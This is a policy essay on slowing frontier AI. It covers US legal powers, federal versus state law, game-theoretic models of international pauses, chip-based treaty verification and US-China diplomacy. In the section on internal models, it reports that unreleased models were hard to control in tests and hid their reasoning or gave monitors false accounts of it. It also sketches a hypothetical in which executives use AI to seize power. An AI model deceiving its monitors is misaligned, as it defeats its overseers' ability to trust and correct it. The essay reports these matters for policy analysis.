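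The Act also lets the government compel companies. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use these powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains which powers are well established. The government can certainly require a company to fill defence orders first. It can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, as it did with copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but it has barely used this power since.

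A US president who wanted to slow AI might try to use the Defense Production Act to reserve data centres for defence or safety work, leaving fewer chips for capability research. Companies would argue that Congress wrote the Act to get goods produced, not to stop companies from improving them. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests that the Act's allocation power may be better kept for emergencies.

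The power to demand information is more promising, because a compute cap cannot work without reports on how companies use their chips. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order, since rescinded, to require reports on training and safety tests. The Mercatus Center argues that the Act did not authorise parts of even that order. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and the extension in force when Hegseth made the threat ran only to September 2026.

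Emergency economic powers are even less suited to a slowdown. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. A president might use the act to restrict foreign access to American models, but it gives little power over a US company that trains a model in the United States for its own researchers.

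On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed that law further, holding in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that it does not authorise tariffs. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, the court reasoned that Congress would have granted such a power "clearly and with careful constraints". Three justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. That part of the opinion lacked a majority, so it does not bind lower courts. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) expects the decision to affect executive power well beyond trade but considers the doctrine's future unsettled.

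The ruling prevents a president from using the 1977 law to put a tariff on AI chips, but its indirect effect on a national cap on AI research may matter more. Such a cap would be a decision of vast importance, and neither of these laws clearly mentions one, so a judge who followed the three justices would probably strike the cap down.

In practice the government can do more than its legal powers suggest. Anthropic obeyed the June export order within hours, without waiting for a court to test it. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that Trump's executive order on AI that month rests on broad discretion and avoids ordinary rule-making. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had a framework by October that amounted to licensing new models. It had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.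 Companies that want government contracts and goodwill have good reason to comply. But a slowdown that depends on the president's discretion ends when the president loses interest, and Trump opposes slowing AI.

A new statute would give a slowdown a firmer legal basis. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation". Congress could define the cap, fund auditors, set penalties and choose the condition for lifting the cap, and the next president could not cancel the law by executive order. Companies might still argue that training a model or publishing its output is protected speech. The courts have not settled that question, but a licensing law with clear criteria and quick appeals should be more likely to survive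 a challenge than an improvised ban.

### Whether federal law should override the states

While Congress debates, states can write binding limits, as SB 27 would. A federal law can leave these in place and set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can set a maximum and override stricter state laws. The three main bills before Congress would set a minimum, while the Senate draft described earlier would have set a maximum.

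Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws do not want companies to follow fifty different laws or one state to set the pace for the whole country. California could come close to setting it because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there, but people in other states cannot vote for its legislators. Opponents answer that Congress has passed no comparable limits, so an override could leave developers with no binding rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

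The president cannot cancel state laws on his own. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but the task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Federal agencies also cannot easily displace state laws by writing rules under old statutes. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* gives the example of the FTC, which Congress created in 1914. A court may doubt that a law that old lets the agency override a state's rule on a new AI tool.

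Congress could override state limits without ending a slowdown if it replaced them with equally strict national ones, which would also cover companies that might otherwise leave California. But if the override took effect at once and the federal duties began 18 months later, companies could race freely until then. Most duties in the draft SAFE AI Act would have that delay, but the act avoids the gap by keeping stronger state laws.

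### The lead as a budget

A national law does not bind foreign developers, so its supporters have to ask how long the country can slow down before others catch up. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its normal speed, while the follower moves at a fraction r. The follower gains r − f months of progress each month, so the lead lasts

L/(r − f) months.

If the leader is three months ahead and halves its speed, a follower at full speed catches up in six months. A follower at 80% of full speed takes ten months, and one that moves no faster than the leader never catches up.

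If the follower keeps its full speed, a leader that is L months ahead can delay reaching any given capability by a total of L months before it loses first place. It can use up those months quickly by stopping or slowly by easing off. Any months it uses now will not be available later, when the models may be more dangerous.

Estimates of the lead vary with what they measure. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The AI Futures Project estimated in the summer that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China.

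Comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models they have not released. If those are two months ahead of the public ones, a three-month lead is really a five-month lead, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally good models.

The lead would also last longer if followers slowed down when the leader did. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation, and can use or steal American research. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. China would then be making four to eight months of progress in twelve, which is a third to two-thirds of its present speed.

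If the copied part of China's progress falls in proportion to the leader's speed, the formula gives these results for a leader at half speed.

| Lead | Follower's speed | How long the lead lasts | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Full | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 80% | 10 months | 5 months |
| 4 months | Full | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | Two-thirds | 24 months | 12 months |
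| 8 months | Full | 16 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | Five-sixths | 24 months | 12 months |

Copying therefore matters as much as the size of the lead. With a four-month lead, it raises the delay the United States can accept from four months to twelve. Twelve months is still less than a fifth of the time allowed by the AI Act's original timetable.

Some evidence suggests that followers depend on copying, but it is incomplete. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Kimi's developer Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If true, this shows that the companies found copying useful, but not how much slower they would have been without it. Chinese researchers also publish important methods of their own, and American companies have used some of them. No leading country has yet slowed enough for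 anyone to see whether its followers slow too.

The form of the slowdown would also affect the American lead over China. A compute cap that shifts chips to serving customers could give Chinese companies more answers to train their own models on, at least until they had learned what they could from the existing models. Keeping a model internal prevents this kind of distillation but not theft. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against foreign governments, so if they raced, China could steal a very capable model soon after it was finished. If companies used a slowdown to improve security, the United States might end up with a larger lead in the most capable models than if it had raced.

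A government could also speed up again if a rival came too close. To do this safely, it would need good information about unreleased foreign models, and domestic companies would need to keep the staff and chips to restart quickly.

### What the public wants

Polls show broad support for caution, though the answers depend on the choices offered. In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. In the same survey, about four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both the rules and the lead, so the poll cannot show which they would choose if a slowdown meant losing the lead.

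In an autumn 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and "proven safe" is an easy condition to support because it leaves out the downsides of waiting.

Pew Research Center asked a more neutral question. Did people worry more that the government would go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? In results published in April 2025, 58% chose not far enough and 21% too far. Someone who chose "not far enough" could still oppose a pause, since a law on discrimination or privacy would also count as regulation. None of these polls measures whether people would change their vote over AI.

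The November 2026 elections were a better test of that, and the result was mixed. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the news outlet Transformer. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while those that favour safety rules did well. The groups' results may matter more than the polls, because legislators now have less reason to fear the industry's money.

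From January, Democrats will control the committees that hold hearings, issue subpoenas and decide which bills reach a vote. They will not need the president's agreement to block an override of state laws, but passing a slowdown is harder. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, writes that members of the new Congress want strict AI regulation, but that their bills must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono expects this to favour modest laws.

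Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress, so supporters of AI rules would need many Republican votes. They could instead attach the rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump wants to sign. He would have more reason to accept an audit requirement or reporting duty in such a bill than a cap on research.

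## What makes a slowdown hold between countries

A country that slows AI alone can delay a given capability only until a rival overtakes it, though that delay can be longer than the country's lead if the rival relies on copying. Slowing alone may also make the world less safe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If only the leader adopts a waiting period for AI research, the chance rises to 87%, because the follower can catch up just as models become most dangerous. If the leader instead moves most of its chips from research to customers and safety, the chance falls to 41%. These figures depend on assumed risks and on the assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

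If both countries slow down, neither gains on the other. But each has to know that the other has slowed, and has to detect any cheating early enough to respond.

### When cheating pays

Gan gives a country one point for surviving and up to four for controlling the most advanced AI. The two countries split those four points equally unless one races alone. A catastrophe wipes out all the points. A country loses 0.8 points for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing. The table shows one country's score under four beliefs about the risk. A joint pause carries no risk in the top row and a 10% risk in the others.

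| Risk if one country races / if both race | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 20% / 40% (Gan's example) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 40% / 50% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 70% / 80% | 2.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

In Gan's example, countries have the same incentives as rival companies, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. A joint pause lasts only if each country expects that it would be caught if it cheated.

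If racing alone carries a 40% risk, a country no longer gains by cheating on a joint pause. But it will still race if it expects its rival to, because pausing alone is worse, so each government mainly needs reassurance that the other will pause. At a risk of 70%, a country would pause even if its rival did not. With Gan's other values, a country stops gaining from cheating once the risk from racing alone passes 34%.

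Leaders' beliefs about the danger may matter as much as the terms of a treaty, and those beliefs may differ. A government that saw a 70% risk would pause, and one that saw none would overtake it.

### The time to answer a secret project

In Gan's example, a country that cheats without being detected gets 3.2 points. If the other country finds out in time, it starts racing too and both get 1.0. Cheating is therefore worse on average than complying once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%.

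"In time" means before the cheating country overtakes the one that kept its word. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because 81% of its progress at first comes from copying, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. During a joint pause, though, companies keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Although the gap between the two countries' known models stays the same, a secret project that starts a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years would need 5.7.

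A shorter window calls for more inspections, and at some point they cost more than the pause is worth. The agreement can hold only while

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η.

The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating. w is the window in months, and ξ, which is 0.383 in the example, measures how tempting it is to cheat. The right side is the most monitoring either country would pay for. C is the score for a joint pause, R is the score for a joint race, and η is the price of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27. The two sides are equal when w is 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's window shrinks to that length after 18.9 months of pause.

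| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and let each other check it | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
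| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

Even 18.9 months is less than a third of the time between proposal and application in the AI Act's original timetable. A joint freeze on new AI chips would help, because in this model the window shrinks only as computing power grows.

Gan chose the values of survival and control for illustration, so the dates matter less than the factors that change them. The deterrence is also weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the amount either country would pay for.

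Very high risk can also undermine the agreement. If racing were as dangerous as in Gan's 80% scenario, the leader would rather be overtaken than start racing again, and the follower would know it. The leader's threat to restart would become believable only after about six months of safety research, and the pause could hold only until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the countries would gain so little from pausing that the agreement would fail almost immediately.

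The value of a joint pause depends on what happens after it. If the first country to build the most advanced AI can then protect everyone from the other country's AI, a two-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country instead continues its own dangerous development, the chance is still 79%.

### Two plans for a joint pause

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, which is a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and could do smaller ones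 freely. People could keep using existing models.

Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored site. They would still own the chips and could use them to run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to these sites. The treaty would also ban research into more capable general-purpose AI, since better methods would let developers do more below the limit. Scher and colleagues grant that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the banned work, which makes the ban easier to check.

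The United States and China would run the agreement at first and press others to join. The paper estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by the two countries alone. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls and sanctions, and members could, as a last resort, disrupt a project to build superintelligence. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

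The draft treaty has no end date. The conditions for lifting it might include a track record of several years of solving problems in making AI do what people intend. Scher and colleagues add that leaders could also require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. The safety treaty would then also give time for rules on power, though the draft leaves that choice to governments.

Because no government is ready to sign, the paper sketches a path in six stages:

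1. The American and Chinese leaders rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with it.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems every year and give notice of large training runs.
3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
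6. Developers build it safely.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause development much later. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power and make its research visible. Inspectors would count chips, and companies could train models only in audited data centres.

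Waiting until 2035 would leave several years to develop inspections, and people would have more capable AI to use during the pause. But by then the models could do AI research themselves, so inspectors would have to monitor how companies used models as well as which ones they trained, which is much harder. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier for this reason. Plan A's pause would also last more than three times as long as the one in Gan's main example, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

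### How to check a pause

Each government starts by declaring where its AI chips are, and its rivals compare the list with what their intelligence services know. Inspectors then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could start this at once if governments let them in. A less intrusive option is a chip that reports its own location, which inspectors confirm by timing its replies to servers around the world. A government that extracted the chip's secret key could fake those replies.

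A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors can also compare the number produced with the number declared. This works better for new chips than for chips already sold, which smugglers may have moved.

Inspectors next need to find out what the chips are doing. Each data centre logs its jobs, and inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. They then check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run. With a limit of 10^24 operations, this check must be very precise. If an H100 manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 such chips could do it in three days, less than 1% of its working year. Dean and Larsen hoped to keep the error in companies' own reports to about 6%, so logs alone would not be enough for large sites.

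Inspectors could also limit the speed of the cables that connect groups of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, but could not efficiently join a larger training run. This needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

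Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can reliably spot them, so they would mainly track chips. Other clues include electricity use, satellite images, whistleblowers, and interviews with researchers who have stopped publishing. Smaller sites are easier to hide. A thousand H100s could finish a banned training run in about a month while drawing roughly 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could conceal. A hundred thousand would use as much power as a small city.

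Several weak methods can add up to a fair chance of detection. If four independent methods each had a 2% chance a month of exposing a secret project, together they would have a 38% chance of exposing it within six months and a 62% chance within a year. By Gan's figures, that is enough to deter cheating, though nobody could be confident that every country was complying. Gan assumes that there are no false alarms. American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 were false, and a similar mistake could end a pause that both sides were keeping.

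Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used, though physical access could often substitute for them. Barnett suggests that if inspectors still could not be satisfied, a government could switch off its chips and let a rival confirm that they were off. People would then lose the services those chips had provided.

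### How long checking will stay possible

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and classes five of them as almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is progress in training methods. The computing power needed for a given ability falls by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, would take about five years to train a model using 10^24 operations. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks three years from now. If efficiency grows sixtyfold a year, they could do it in a month one year from now. The treaty would ban the research behind this progress, but for every year that passed before it took effect, negotiators would have to set lower limits or have smaller clusters inspected.

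Other trends make hidden training easier. Companies are publishing ways to train one model across many separate sites, so a government could spread a banned run over clusters each small enough to escape inspection. Chips are reaching more countries through sales and smuggling. Governments that expect a treaty may also stockpile them.

Once a dangerous model has been trained, it may be impossible to control by treaty. Nobody can yet prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted, and the largest open-weight models are only about a terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. AI that can do AI research would also make interviewing human researchers a much less useful way to check compliance. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect such AI in 2027 without a slowdown, two years before the agreement in Plan A.

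Barnett gives no date by which governments must act, because nobody knows in advance which model or how many untracked chips would make it too late. He recommends cheap preparations that would not slow AI now. Governments could record where chips are, sell small buyers access to data centres rather than chips, keep chip-making in few countries and pay for better monitoring tools.

### Where diplomacy stands

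The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not publicly discussed a joint limit on development. The talks date from a November 2023 summit in San Francisco, according to Fudan University. When officials met in Geneva the following May, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two governments then held no official AI talks for over two years.

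Trump and Xi Jinping revived talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards that the two leading AI powers needed to work together (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue by November. Their statements are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither government said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xi said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

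Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). At the same summit, Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump accepted that the risks needed careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026) but vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

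The United Nations has a wider membership but less leverage. In July 2026 it brought all 193 member states to Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) says the session drew on the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can bind a government. But if the panel helped governments move closer to agreement about the risk, it could change their incentives, as in the table of scores above.

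### Whether an agreement is out of reach

Sceptics can argue first that both governments have reasons to refuse a slowdown. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Scher and colleagues admit that a treaty like theirs would give up that lead. A pause that only froze the gap would keep China in second place. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

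Inspections could also reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can tell what an AI chip is doing may learn about military planning or a company's best methods. Gan's price of monitoring doesn't include this risk, so the example probably makes agreement look easier than it is.

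Past treaties give sceptics more support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for about two decades. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. In 2019 the United States, citing Russian violations, withdrew from a missile treaty meant to last indefinitely. Nobody could force the United States or China to keep an AI treaty without risking war.

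Supporters reply that the ban on biological weapons had no inspections, whereas under the START treaties Washington and Moscow let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. They add that an AI agreement would need to bring together fewer leading powers than a climate agreement does, and that the United States and China would both suffer from a catastrophe. Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. Bessent similarly said he thinks the race for AI supremacy will not affect the military pledge.

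In the staged approach, the two countries' military pledge resembles a first-stage promise, and their incident channel belongs to the second stage. Neither government has announced the harder second-stage steps, which are regular reports on its most powerful systems and notice of large training runs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process". The United States has the beginnings of such an agency in CAISI, but no law gives it access to every frontier model.

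American chip controls may both help and hinder an agreement. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity gives the leader 1.3 more months to respond to cheating, while halving the rate of copying gives it 2.9 more. Better security at American laboratories could therefore give the leader more time than chip controls do. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect tighter controls to push China towards making its own chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chipmaking. But if it succeeds, inspectors will have to track a second supply chain and will no longer be able to rely on a few factories outside China for a count of its chips.

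## Rules that spread control over AI

Any slowdown strict enough to last gives a regulator, an auditor, an international inspector or some other body power over AI developers. It also shifts power between companies before legislators have used any of the extra time. Rules to spread control over AI therefore have to deal with power that comes from the slowdown as well as the power AI companies already have.

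### Who gains from a slowdown

Rules that delay new models usually favour companies that already sell good ones. Audits add to their advantage by creating what Khan calls a tollbooth for start-ups.

Slowing deployment can also spread power. If a limit applies only to the largest developers, as SB 27's would, smaller rivals can catch up and give customers a second supplier of equally good models.

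Governments can gain even more control over AI than companies can. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how US officials came to decide when companies could release models, although Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 said it authorised no mandatory licence. After the order against Anthropic on 12 June, OpenAI told officials which partners would get GPT-5.6 first, and waited until July for approval to launch it broadly.

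The think tank warns that under an unpublished framework, a president could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. He could also hold back a model that competed with a company his family had invested in. Both examples are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

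### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates described models that were hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Staff were debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

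The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot measure the gap between internal and public models. But the companies have shown some of what their internal models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

Keeping a model internal delays its release but doesn't slow the development of the next one. Criminals can't buy access, but neither can hospitals, universities or rival companies. Meanwhile, the developer's executives can use the model for research and advice that nobody else can get. Mills reports that some insiders would let outsiders use the strongest models only through products for particular fields, such as science. The company would then decide which fields got help and on what terms.

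*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a worse possibility, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers use a new model to seize political power. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom can refuse to take part or reveal the plan. A small group with very capable AI might need hardly anyone else. No public evidence suggests that an AI company is planning this, but a rule that covers only the release of models would do nothing to prevent it.

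The AI Futures Project expects that if companies had to wait nine months before using a new model in their own AI research, they would often release it first. The public would then see what the model could do before it helped to build a stronger one. This works only if the company is willing and allowed to release the model.

### Brakes that officials could aim at one company

An official who wants to punish or favour a company needs room for judgement, secrecy or a choice of whom to investigate. Ways of slowing AI differ in how much of each they allow.

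| Brake | What officials decide | How easily they could target one company |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI sales | Whether a sale counts | With difficulty |
| Cap on computing power for research | Which jobs count as research | With difficulty, except by auditing one company harder |
| Waiting period for research | When a model was finished and what it is doing | With difficulty, except by auditing one company harder |
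| Licence with published tests | Whether a model passed, and how quickly | Fairly easily, by delaying |
| Limit on estimated risk | How dangerous a company is | Easily |
| Order to a single company | Almost everything | Very easily |

A company could still bribe officials to ignore a breach of a cap, but the AI Futures Project thinks investigators would catch this more easily than a biased risk assessment. Whether the company's chips exceeded the limit is a matter of fact, but nobody can prove that an assessor's opinion was dishonest. Prosecutors could also enforce a cap selectively. Under SB 27, only California's attorney general could bring a case, so one elected official could ignore a friendly company's violations.

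The order of 12 June 2026 is at the other extreme. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of targeted, company-specific action. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that an annex to a later letter named the organisations that could use Mythos 5 again.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, but restricted foreigners from every country. The department also treated answering a foreigner's question as exporting the model, although the user never sees the model's parameters or code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the department withdrew its controls a week later (Cyber Security News,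 *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), which left judges little time to rule. Officials can thus use a short order to pressure a company without having to defend the order in court.

Congress could reduce the danger now. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, a right to challenge the decision in court and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule it. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose holding export orders to the same standards as the rest of AI law. Otherwise, they argue, an administration could ignore the new law and keep using its "kill switch".

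Beier and MacCarthy would also treat a company's audit as approved after a set time, as in merger reviews. Officials could then no longer punish a company by delaying its application, but an unsafe model could be approved if an honest agency ran out of time. A legislature could avoid both problems by sending overdue cases to a judge. Khan adds that a regulator free to revise its standards is always open to influence from the company with the most expertise. Requiring the regulator to publish drafts and answer comments would slow revisions but let other people object.

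### Competition law and access duties

Competition law can weaken a dominant company's control by giving its customers and suppliers alternatives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, describes how established companies could hold back new laboratories by controlling access to chips or customers, signing exclusive supply deals, bundling products or suing over patents. Courts can already ban much of this, and can sometimes order a company to share what its rivals need.

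The best evidence that forced sharing works comes from the Bell telephone company. In 1956, Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation by other companies, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated the telephone business, and free patents were not enough to let rivals in. A duty to share AI methods might similarly do little for a lab that could not get chips or reach customers.

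Competition cases are also slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. In September 2025 a judge ordered the company to share some search data with rivals and barred exclusive deals to distribute its products, including the Gemini chatbot. Google appealed. If one frontier model came out every four months, 14 would have come out between the lawsuit and the order.

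Congress could act faster by passing a law that splits companies up. A bill that Senator Sanders introduced in June 2026, mainly to create a public fund, would make large companies separate their AI businesses from the rest within 90 days. The AI company could not own the other businesses, lend to them or share directors with them, according to Thomson Reuters. That would stop a large technology company from using search or cloud profits to subsidise its models, but the newly independent AI company would still have as much control over those models as before.

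More competition can also make a slowdown harder to maintain, because each new frontier developer is another company that might abandon it. Regulators can reduce this conflict by opening cloud computing and AI product markets to competition without encouraging more companies to train frontier models.

### Public computing power and public models

A government that owns chips or models can refuse a private supplier's terms and give researchers access that no company would sell them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that states and citizens need AI of their own so that they don't depend entirely on companies, and that public, private and open-source models should check one another. Legislatures mainly have to provide the money.

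Several public computing schemes exist, but they are small. A US pilot, the National AI Research Resource, has given researchers computing time since January 2024. The task force that designed it wanted $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent almost a thousand times that annual amount, about $420 billion, on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and the group's report is due by January 2027.

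Switzerland has gone furthest towards a public model. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its training data and methods. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, or 6% of the threshold in SB 53. Apertus is well behind the most capable models, but a Swiss hospital or court can run it without a foreign company's permission, and anyone can examine how it was trained.

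Public models fail if funding stops, because they soon fall behind and people return to private ones. Public ownership can also give a government too much power, since ministers who control the best model can use it against opponents. An independent board and open access for universities would help. A slowdown at the frontier would make a public project more useful, since its model would take longer to go out of date.

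### A public stake in AI companies

Proposals for public shareholdings range from a small gift of shares to a compulsory transfer of half of each company. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested a 5% public stake in each leading company. OpenAI had already proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, according to the American Action Forum.

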